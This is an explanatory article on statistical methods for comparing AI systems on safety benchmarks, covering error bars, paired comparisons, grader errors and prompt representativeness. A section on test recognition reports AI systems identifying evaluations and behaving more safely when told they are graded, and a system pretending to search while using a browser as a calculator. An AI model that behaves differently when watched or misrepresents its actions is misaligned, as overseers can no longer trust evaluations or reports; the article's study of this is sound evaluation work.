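# Comparing AI systems on safety benchmarks: standard error bars or misspecification-robust model comparison?

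## Score differences, error bars and wrong models

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, behaves when someone asks it for harmful help or gives it a chance to do harm. Developers run these tests before releasing a system, and researchers run them to compare systems. Both usually summarize the results as one percentage per system. That percentage depends partly on chance, because a benchmark has a limited number of prompts and many systems answer the same prompt differently on different tries. Two equally safe systems will therefore rarely get exactly the same score.

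Analysts usually express this luck with the standard error. Statisticians also have methods for cases where the statistical model behind an analysis is wrong, as it nearly always is to some degree. Whether those methods should replace the standard error when people compare AI systems depends largely on which "model" is wrong and what the analyst was using it for.

### What a benchmark result consists of

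One example is AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) used Llama Guard 3, an AI system that classifies text, to check each answer. The classifier marked an answer unsafe if it found a violation in any of several categories, such as malicious code, harassment or scams. The score is the number of unsafe answers divided by 520.

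Other graders allow a middle verdict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared 26 small language models, using a judge that scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and reported separate rates for harmful, safe and ambiguous answers. Changing the grader alone can change the scores. When Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 4.8, it also switched to a newer grader. The old one tended to score answers at the extremes of the scale, while the new one caught moderate violations that might earlier have passed as harmless.

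Suppose system A gives 52 unsafe answers to the 520 AdvBench requests (10%) and system B gives 78 (15%). The score difference is A's mean score minus B's on the same prompts, here −5 percentage points. A higher score means more unsafe answers, so a negative difference means A did better.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

Repeating the test on system A with 520 new prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different rate. The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of that rate over many such repetitions. For a share $p$ of $n$ independently drawn prompts, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.3 percentage points for A. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate, so A's interval runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%.

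This is the method in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), which treats the prompts as draws from an unseen "question universe". The target quantity (the number that the score should estimate) is then the average over the whole universe, and the 520 prompts are a sample used to estimate it. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a roughly normal curve under mild conditions, whatever the individual scores look like. The approximation depends on having many draws, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, accept it for benchmarks with thousands of items but argue that it gives poor error bars on small, specialised ones.

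The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. If people repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals should contain the target quantity. The percentage that actually do is called coverage, and a "95%" interval with 80% coverage is too narrow. Comparing two systems also requires an interval for the difference between their scores, which analysts can usually make narrower by comparing the results prompt by prompt.

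### Likelihood, divergence and misspecification

In the rest of the argument, a statistical model is a family of probability distributions with parameters that an analyst fits to data. Nothing so far has involved one. The simplest such model for benchmark results treats every answer as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "unsafe" with probability $p$. The likelihood of a value of $p$ is the probability of the observed data under the model at that value. For system A it is $p^{52}(1-p)^{468}$, which peaks at $p = 0.10$. The data are about 290 times as probable at $p = 0.10$ as at $p = 0.15$.

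Kullback-Leibler divergence turns the same idea into a distance of sorts between distributions. It is the average loss in log probability from predicting with a distribution $Q$ when the truth is $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If a system's true unsafe rate is 10% and a forecaster uses 15%, the loss is about 0.011 per prompt in natural logarithms. Over 520 prompts that adds up to 5.7, and $e^{5.7}$ is roughly the same factor of 290 as before. The divergence is zero only when the distributions match. It is not symmetric, since swapping the two rates changes the loss to 0.012.

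A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. Suppose a tester puts each of the 520 prompts to system A ten times, and A gives unsafe answers to 52 of them every time and to the other 468 never. At $p = 0.10$, the coin model predicts that only about 181 prompts will draw ten safe answers and practically none will draw ten unsafe ones, and no other value of $p$ fits the results either.

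An analyst can still fit the coin model by maximum likelihood while admitting that it is wrong, which is called quasi-maximum likelihood. The estimate then converges to the best-fitting parameter, the value that brings the model closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. In this example that value is the overall unsafe rate, 10%, so the wrong model gets the average right. But its standard error is too small. The coin model treats the 5,200 answers as independent and gives 0.4 points, while the correct figure for a universe of prompts is still 1.3 because the repeats added no information about new prompts.

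The bootstrap estimates sampling variation without a formula. The analyst draws 520 results with replacement from A's 520 results, calculates the unsafe rate, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of those rates is a bootstrap interval. For a simple average like this one, it nearly matches the ordinary interval, because the spread of the resampled rates is also about 1.3 points. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and warned researchers against using bootstrap intervals at that size.

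### Two things called a model

AI researchers call Claude or GPT a model, and statisticians call the biased coin a model. The context usually makes clear which is meant, but not in an argument that starts from "all models are wrong", because the phrase sounds equally true of both.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, analyses benchmark results with generalized linear mixed models. Put simply, these are regressions in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the ability of the AI system and the difficulty of the question. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the study applied them to 22 AI systems on three benchmarks. The statistical model here is the regression, not the AI systems under test, and it can be misspecified, for instance if questions that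 one system finds hard are easy for another in a way the regression leaves out. NIST acknowledges that the approach needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but sees it as an advantage that analysts can check some of them.

The claim that two AI systems are "both imperfect models of the true behaviour distribution" treats each AI system itself as a statistical model. There is some basis for this, because a language model assigns probabilities to text and its developer fitted its parameters largely by maximum likelihood. Given a sample of reference answers, one could calculate the probability each system assigns to them and estimate which system is closer, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the distribution they came from.

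Safety benchmarks like AdvBench, however, have no reference answers and don't record log probabilities. The grader reads what the system wrote and marks it safe or unsafe. It is also unclear what the true behaviour distribution would be. If it means what system A actually does across prompts, then A is the source of that distribution and cannot be a wrong model of it. If it means what an ideally safe assistant would do, somebody has to write down or collect that assistant's behaviour first. Even then, a system that refuses all 520 requests in three words and one that refuses them in three paragraphs would both have a harm rate of zero, but their wording could differ from the ideal assistant's by very different amounts.

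### The proposal, and the case for leaving things alone

Roughly, the argument for retiring the standard error is that every model in the comparison is wrong, so an analyst should use methods that do not require a correct model. The analyst would use robust standard errors, which stay valid for the best-fitting parameter of a misspecified model, and the Takeuchi criterion, which compares statistical models by their expected fit to new data without assuming that any of them is correct. The analyst would also run formal tests of which of two wrong models is closer to the truth and put bootstrap intervals around the results.

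In the example with ten answers per prompt, the coin model's standard error was too small by a factor of three, and a robust standard error that grouped the answers by prompt would have revealed the problem. In large samples, robust methods also give nearly the same answer as the textbook ones when the model is right, so they seem to have little downside.

The ordinary interval around an average requires only that the analyst treat the right units as independent draws and have enough of them. Computing it doesn't involve fitting a likelihood, so there is no need for a method that protects against a wrong one.

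### How people report results now

Many published comparisons have no error bars for a robust method to replace. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. That figure is less precise than its decimal suggests, because when two reviewers each coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement across all the survey's questions averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The survey also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and only 8.1% of the papers were about alignment, so it describes academic practice more than developers' safety testing.

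*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), a smaller review of studies of AI in hiring, similarly found that 21 of the 28 reports of results gave only a point estimate. Arawjo notes that two common industry tools for running evaluations, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, also offered no measure of uncertainty at the time of writing.

OpenAI's *path to astra* states that its system Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a system out of its safeguards), against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no confidence interval for either number. The omission probably does little harm here, because a gap that size would be more than five standard errors wide even with only 100 prompts.

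Error bars matter more when the gap between scores is smaller. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% (± 0.73%) of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% (± 0.16%) for Claude Opus 5. Neither the table nor its caption defines the ±. The sizes of the ± values are also puzzling. By the simple formula, the Opus 5 figure would need about fifteen times as many graded answers as the Fable 5.1 figure, unless the calculation differs between the two rows.

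AI developers often publish error bars without saying what they represent, as Arawjo describes in the essay *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Scale AI, which runs public leaderboards, printed means with a ± and called it only a "range". Anthropic said that one set of bars came from bootstrap sampling within problems, but didn't say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The evaluation group METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that plotted clearly labelled 95% intervals. Labels matter because readers tend to assume that any error bar is nearly certain to contain the true value, but a bar of one standard error either side contains it only about 68% of the time.

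Whether a reported ± means one standard error or half of a 95% interval can change the conclusion. On a test of long conversations about child safety, Anthropic reported appropriate behaviour in 91% (± 4%) of conversations for Claude Opus 4.8 and 83% (± 6%) for Opus 4.7, and described the improvement as within the margin of error. If each ± is half of a 95% interval and the two results are independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 1 to 15 points. That excludes zero, but so narrowly that rounding in the reported figures could change the result. If each ± is instead one standard error, the interval runs from about −6 to 22 points, which leaves it unclear whether Opus 4.8 is better on this test.

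Even a clearly labelled error bar would leave out some variation. Opus 4.8 scored 97.98% (± 0.11%) on the single-question harmful request test in its own system card. In July 2026, Anthropic published the card for Opus 5, which listed the same system at 97.46% (± 0.13%). Anthropic attributed the change to routine updates of the evaluation. The shift is about four times the size of either error bar.

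## Deciding what the comparison should estimate

Before computing an interval for the difference between two AI systems, an analyst has to decide which difference to estimate. For most safety benchmarks, it is the difference in how often the systems produce harmful output. An analyst who treats both systems as wrong models of some true behaviour would instead estimate the difference in how close each comes to a reference distribution. Leaderboards often rank systems by a fitted rating, so the analyst could also estimate the gap between two ratings. A system can be better by one of these measures and worse by another, and the measures require different data.

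### What each target needs

Measuring a harmful-output rate requires prompts, a written rule for what counts as harmful, and a person or program to apply it. The rule can change the result a great deal. Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, built 480 prompts from 24 scenarios of biomedical misuse and graded answers on four levels: refusal, general concepts, partial technical detail and a complete procedure. If everything from partial detail upwards counts as a failure, Qwen 3.7 Max failed more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 64.0% to 49.2%. If only complete procedures count, DeepSeek failed more often, by 5.8% to 4.0%. That second gap is about nine answers and could easily be luck, but the stricter rule still removes Qwen's fifteen-point deficit. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone could have used the information disclosed.

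Measuring how close a system is to a reference distribution also requires reference behaviour. The analyst can sort answers into a few categories and compare the share in each, instead of working with the probabilities of whole texts, but someone must still supply the reference shares.

A fitted rating needs results that link many systems, such as votes on which of two answers is safer, and a statistical model that uses those results to place the systems on one scale. Readers can interpret a gap of 50 rating points only through that model, but they can check a harm rate by counting harmful answers.

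For most safety decisions, the harm rate seems the natural choice because, unlike divergences and ratings, it can be converted into a number of harmful answers. If a system receives a million requests like those in the test, a harm rate four percentage points higher means 40,000 more harmful answers.

### Whether a true behaviour distribution exists

A benchmark's "true behaviour distribution" is a standard that somebody chose, whereas the distribution of tomorrow's rainfall, or of the words people write after a given sentence, is a fact about the world. Two careful safety teams could disagree about how an AI system should answer a question about dangerous drug doses without either being mistaken about any fact, and there is no population of correct answers to sample from.

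Expert judgement is one possible stand-in. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist labelled every option in 200 multiple-choice questions, marking the wrong options that could lead to serious harm. A second radiologist relabelled them all without seeing the first set of labels. Labels like these identify the best answer and the dangerous ones, but estimating how often a good assistant should help, hedge or refuse would require answers from many experts to the same prompt.

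Experts also disagree about which answers are safe. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, asked three physicians to mark AI-written medical answers as safe or unsafe. On one set of 72 answers, two physicians agreed closely (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the third agreed with them much less (0.51 to 0.57). Afrasyab threw out another batch because the physician who rated it had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, after calling only 5.8% unsafe in an earlier batch, and had given nearly identical reasons throughout.

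An easier substitute is to label each prompt "should refuse" or "should help" and count how often a system complies. But a system that refuses more often is not necessarily less harmful. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four AI systems 9,415 Chinese prompts on risky subjects. Judging by refusal phrases in the answers, Kimi-K2.5 refused 31.7% of the prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 11.9%. Yet 28.4% of Kimi's answers were unsafe, compared with 23.6% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek evidently gave many safe answers that were not refusals.

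Forecasts come closest to having a truth they can be checked against. When two systems give probabilities for the same events, an analyst can use the outcomes of many such events to estimate which system's probabilities were closer to the truth, without asking an expert. The language of wrong models fits well there. A safety test can also serve as a forecast. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI predicted how often a new system would misbehave in 20 ways, then measured the rates in real conversations after its release. But the outcome they predicted is a set of misbehaviour rates, so the study supports using the harm rate as the target and gives no ideal distribution of answers.

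### Closer to the reference but more harmful

Suppose a committee settles on a reference anyway, and an analyst sorts the answers of two systems into three categories.

| | Helpful | Refusing | Harmful | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0 |
| System A | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.186 |
| System B | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.017 |

The divergences are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For system B the sum is

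$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.69}+0.29\ln\frac{0.29}{0.27}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.04}\approx 0.017$$

B is about eleven times closer to the reference than A is, but it gives four times as many harmful answers. Kullback-Leibler divergence depends only on the probabilities, so swapping the labels "refusing" and "harmful" throughout the table would not change any divergence. A's 30-point shift from helping to refusing therefore produces a much larger divergence than B's 3-point shift towards harm.

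Some people might still prefer B because A refuses twice as often as the reference. That is a reasonable view about how much harm is worth accepting for more help. Readers can make this choice themselves if the analyst reports the rates of harm and refusal. An analyst who reports only the divergence makes it for them, using a formula that treats harm like any other outcome.

The problem remains even if the reference in the table, which is harmful 1% of the time, is changed to 0.70, 0.30 and 0. B is still much closer, at 0.042 against 0.189 for A. Under this stricter reference, a system that helped and refused in the right ratio could give harmful answers 17% of the time before it was as far away as A. Under the original reference, a system that never gave a harmful answer would be infinitely far away, because it would assign zero probability to something the reference sometimes does.

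The result also depends on the categories. If the analyst merges "helpful" and "refusing" into "harmless", A matches the reference exactly and B is now further away, although neither system has changed its behaviour.

Safety and agreement with a reference often improve together. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 AI systems a clinician's notes on each question, average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% and high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. When the systems used search results instead, replacing a single search with a multi-step one raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%. An increase of one or two questions in 200 is weak evidence that the multi-step search was more dangerous, but it is still a reason to measure harm directly.

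### When the grader makes mistakes

Even with the harm rate as the target, a benchmark normally measures how often the grader *calls* an answer harmful. Suppose the true harm rates are 2% for system A and 6% for system B, and the grader catches 90% of harmful answers from both. It also wrongly flags 5% of A's safe answers but only 1% of B's. The observed rates are then

$$\text{A: }0.90\times0.02+0.05\times0.98=6.7\%$$

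$$\text{B: }0.90\times0.06+0.01\times0.94=6.3\%$$

System A, the safer one, now looks slightly worse. With 520 prompts, and treating the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval for A's rate minus B's would run from about −2.6 to 3.4 points, which already excludes the true difference of −4. Adding prompts would narrow the interval around the wrong value. With roughly 36,000 prompts, it would exclude zero, and the analyst would confidently conclude that A was more harmful. Robust standard errors and the bootstrap would not help, because they use the same faulty labels.

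Graders can easily treat two systems differently if their styles differ. *SARSteer* (2025) compared an AI grader with human annotators on 500 answers. The grader missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous. With that grader, a system that explains its refusals would look more harmful than one that refuses without explanation.

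Afrasyab found a large difference of this kind by having two AI graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, mark the same medical answers. GPT-5.4-nano's unsafe rate was 54 percentage points higher than Sonnet's for answers by Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only 5 points higher for answers by Grok 4.3. Physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe, and sided with Sonnet on all 46 that they could judge. In a separate sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians called unsafe, but also flagged 45% of the safe ones.

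### How large grader errors are

The 90% catch rate in the example is higher than some recent measurements. Yang and colleagues tested seven specialised safety graders on answers to prompts that disguised a risky request, for instance by encoding it or spreading it over the first letters of several lines. The graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. These were hard cases, and other AI systems produced most of the reference labels, while experts checked a sample.

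Graders did better in other studies. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with a human annotator about which answers gave harmful help, with a kappa of 0.86 on 185 answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 93% of 200 answers. Most of its errors were harmful answers it failed to flag, which made the gap between the safer and the more harmful system look smaller than it was.

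A single agreement figure can hide errors that are mostly of one kind. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether AI systems respect human rights, the grader Fanar missed violations fourteen to twenty times as often as it raised a false alarm, unless its instructions included worked examples. Accuracy also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting violence. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which checked graders against human labels on answers to attempted jailbreaks, accuracy depended on which system had written the answer.

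The wording of the grader's instructions also affects the measured rate of harmful answers. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six AI systems to each of the 400 harmful requests in the benchmark HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded all the answers under twelve sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. The order of some pairs of systems also changed. For example, GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The answers were the same throughout, so all of these changes came from the grading. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which wording was the most accurate.

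Grader errors don't always change a ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped its labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements, and the ranking of the systems barely changed. But random flips affect every system in much the same way, so the simulation doesn't rule out systematic bias, including the kind that reversed the ranking of A and B in the example.

### Correcting for the grader

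If the analyst knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true harm rate. Let $c$ be the share of harmful answers that the grader catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}-f}{c-f}$$

This correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI graders. The corrected rate is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 2% for system A and 6% for system B.

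In practice the error rates come from a sample of answers that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an interval that takes this into account. For an observed rate $p$ on $n$ prompts and a corrected rate $\theta$, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_1}}{(c-f)^2}$$

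where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of safe and harmful answers that people labelled. With 520 prompts, 200 labelled safe answers and 50 labelled harmful ones, the standard error of A's corrected 2% is about 2.2 points. The uncorrected rate has a standard error of only 1.1 points, but it is an estimate of the wrong number. When harm is rare, most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so labels on safe answers are especially valuable. The method also takes the human labels as the truth, which the physicians' disagreements suggest is not always safe.

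Measuring a grader's error rates once and applying them to every system saves money on human labels, but it can leave the ranking wrong. In the example, using the average false-alarm rate of 3% for both systems gives corrected harm rates of 4.3% for A and 3.8% for B. A still wrongly appears more harmful than B, and the gap is slightly wider than before the correction.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same failure with real data. It compares two AI systems, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma's true score, according to the key, was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, the uncorrected results put Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting with shared error rates put it 33.0 points lower, with a 95% interval from −49.3 to −19.4. Using separate error rates for each system produced an interval that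 included the true difference, but it ran from −63.5 to 52.8 points. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, so the divisor $c-f$ was close to zero and magnified every error.

Another method in the same comparison starts from each system's human-labelled answers and uses the grader only to make the estimate more precise. Its estimate of 14.9 points was in the right direction but too large. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates separately for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ between systems. That seems sensible for safety benchmarks too, which usually have no answer key that would reveal the mistake.

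### Test prompts and real use

Even with perfect grading, a benchmark measures the harm rate only on the prompts it contains. Yang and colleagues used 538 plain prompts and 8,877 disguised ones. Kimi-K2.5 gave unsafe answers less often than DeepSeek-V3.2 on the plain prompts (1.9% against 3.4%, a difference of only eight answers) but more often on the disguised ones (30.1% against 24.9%). Because 94% of the prompts are disguised, DeepSeek has the lower overall rate. At these rates, the two systems would tie if disguised prompts made up about 22% of the total, and Kimi would have the lower rate if they made up less. Treating the prompts as a random sample can widen the interval, but it doesn't change the mix of prompts being sampled.

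Developers often choose difficult prompts on purpose because rare failures might otherwise never appear, but such prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that had drawn bad answers from earlier systems. Williams and colleagues tested whether scores on these prompts predicted which kinds of harmful content would become more or less common after a new release. Among the kinds whose real frequency changed by at least half, the scores predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance.

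Their alternative was to take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new system write the next reply. This got the direction right in 92% of the same comparisons. It predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming nothing would change, and it underestimated the rate of one misbehaviour (using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search) by a factor of 21. The method also needs private user data. When run on WildChat instead, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, it picked the better-behaved of two systems about 64% of the time.

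These checks used the same AI grader before and after release, so they test how well the prompts represented real use but would not detect an error that the grader made both times.

### Systems that recognise a test

AI systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests, and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The tests covered coding, mathematics, and situations that tempt a system to scheme or cheat, so the result may not carry over to a list of harmful requests like AdvBench. Spotting a test is also easier when asked to look for one, but GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of the runs that tempted it to misbehave, compared with 0.018%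 of real conversations.

Whether this changes harm rates is harder to establish. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 mostly small AI systems that anyone can download, and 24 of them could tell tests from real use better than chance. A further experiment on 35 systems added a sentence to HarmBench requests saying that a grader would assess the answer. The average rate of harmful compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling the systems instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Perhaps any remark about the setting makes these systems more careful, whether or not it suggests that they are being observed.

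The average shift matters less for a comparison than how much the shift varies between systems. If both systems became safer by the same number of points during a test, the difference between their scores would not change. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, however, the sentences about graders and real situations lowered some systems' harmful compliance by as much as 44 points. Calling the request hypothetical raised one system's rate by 30 points but made no difference on average.

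Some developers now check for the problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety evaluations with ordinary use by how often the AI system Beam mentioned being in a test. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. This is somewhat reassuring, though a system could recognise a test without mentioning it.

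More realistic tests may not fully solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that AI systems probably don't yet perform. A system suddenly put in charge of such a task would have good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the details. There would also be no real conversations to sample for comparison, so an interval from the test could describe only how the two systems behave in that simulation.

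## The standard interval for a score difference

Once an analyst has chosen the difference in harm rates as the target and has a grader good enough to measure it, they still have to estimate how far chance could have moved the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which Anthropic's article about a "question universe" summarizes, details the standard method for AI benchmarks. The full method does more than the simple formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ suggests, and any replacement has to outperform the full method.

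### Unpaired and paired errors

For $n$ prompts drawn independently from the question universe, with score $s_i$ on prompt $i$ and average score $\bar s$, the standard error of the average is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

When every score is 0 or 1, the general formula gives practically the same result as the simple one. The two differ when a grader also gives half marks. If 10% of answers score 1, 20% score 0.5 and the rest score 0, the simple formula overstates the standard error by about a fifth. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on the Llama 3 models. The general formula makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and for a plain average it is already the robust standard error.

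If two systems have separate scores and standard errors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}$$

In the AdvBench example, system A gave 52 unsafe answers to 520 prompts and system B gave 78. The unpaired standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.05 points, so the 95% interval for A minus B runs from −9.0 to −1.0.

That is the right calculation when the systems answered different prompts. When they answered the same ones, the analyst can subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and treat these paired differences $d_i$ as the sample:

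$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose 40 prompts drew unsafe answers from both systems, 12 from A only and 38 from B only. The average difference is still −5 points, but its standard error falls to 1.34 points and the interval runs from −7.6 to −2.4. Without pairing, the analyst would need about 2.3 times as many prompts for the same precision.

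Pairing helps because some requests are hard for almost every system. If the benchmark happens to contain many of them, both harm rates go up and the difference between them hardly moves. In symbols,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n}$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the average scores the two systems would get on a prompt over many tries. If the systems fail on unrelated prompts, the covariance is zero and pairing gains nothing. It can even widen the interval. If A's 52 failures and B's 78 had not overlapped at all, the paired standard error would have been 2.18 points.

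In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the benefit of pairing on 40 pairs of systems from a public leaderboard. The paired method needed fewer prompts for every pair, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15). These were tests of accuracy, and the gain on a safety benchmark could be larger or smaller. An outsider who has only two published percentages can't pair the results, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the scores.

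### Luck in the prompts and luck in the answers

A system's score depends on which prompts the benchmark contains and on how the system happens to answer them. Miller writes each score as $s_i=x_i+\epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the system's average on that prompt and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of a particular answer, with variance $\sigma_i^2$. The variance of the overall score is then

$$\text{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\text{Var}(x)+\text{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

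Asking each prompt $K$ times and averaging the results divides the second term by $K$ but leaves the first alone.

In Miller's example, the chance $x$ of scoring 1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, so $\text{Var}(x)=1/12$. A single answer has variance $x(1-x)$, which averages 1/6 across the prompts. The total variance per prompt is therefore 1/4 with one answer and $1/12+1/(6K)$ with $K$ answers. Two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

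Adding new prompts, if they are available, is better than repeating existing ones. Doubling the number of prompts requires as many answers as asking each one twice, but it halves the variance. Repetition makes more sense when good prompts are expensive to write. Its benefit also depends on how consistent the system is. Repeats add no information if the system always gets the same verdict on the same prompt, but they are as useful as new prompts if it has the same 10% chance of giving an unsafe answer to every prompt.

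Repeated answers help somewhat more in a comparison than for a single score, because the random variation in A's answers is independent of that in B's and lowers the correlation between their scores. If the underlying averages in Miller's example have a correlation of 0.5, single answers have a correlation of only about 0.17. Sampling four answers per prompt from each system instead of one would cut the variance of the paired difference by 60%.

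Miller advises against removing the luck by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a system chooses its words, unless the analyst wants to study the system at low temperature. In the extreme case, a system that always gives its likelier answer would have an average of 0 or 1 on every prompt. In the evenly spread example, that raises $\text{Var}(x)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than before. Lowering the temperature can also change the score, since a system with a 10% chance of an unsafe answer to each prompt would look perfectly safe if it always gave its likelier answer.

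Multiple-choice tests offer a better solution, because the analyst can use the probability of each option instead of sampling an answer. *Safety Game* (2025), which proposes a way to make AI systems safer without retraining them, calculated exact likelihoods over a fixed set of answers, so the only remaining uncertainty came from the number of questions. For a score of 80%, the 95% margin would be about 0.7 points on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions, and 5.3 points on another of the paper's benchmarks, which has 221. Using option probabilities doesn't work for harm rates on free-text answers, which have to be generated and graded.

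Some users care only about the prompts they tested, for example when checking whether an updated model still refuses a fixed list of requests. They can leave out the variation between prompts, but they still need to account for randomness in the answers, which they can't estimate from one answer per prompt.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

The same split gives Miller's formula for planning a test. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ between two systems, the analyst needs about

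$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of $x_A-x_B$, while $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the average variances of single answers. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the squared term in front is about 7.85.

Miller applies this to a 3-point difference between systems whose answers involve no randomness and whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, gets 969 prompts, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The example mistakenly uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$. Its assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 prompts would be enough. But safety tests usually score one random answer per prompt, and the same formula then gives about 3,600. A general minimum of 1,000 is therefore low for differences that small.

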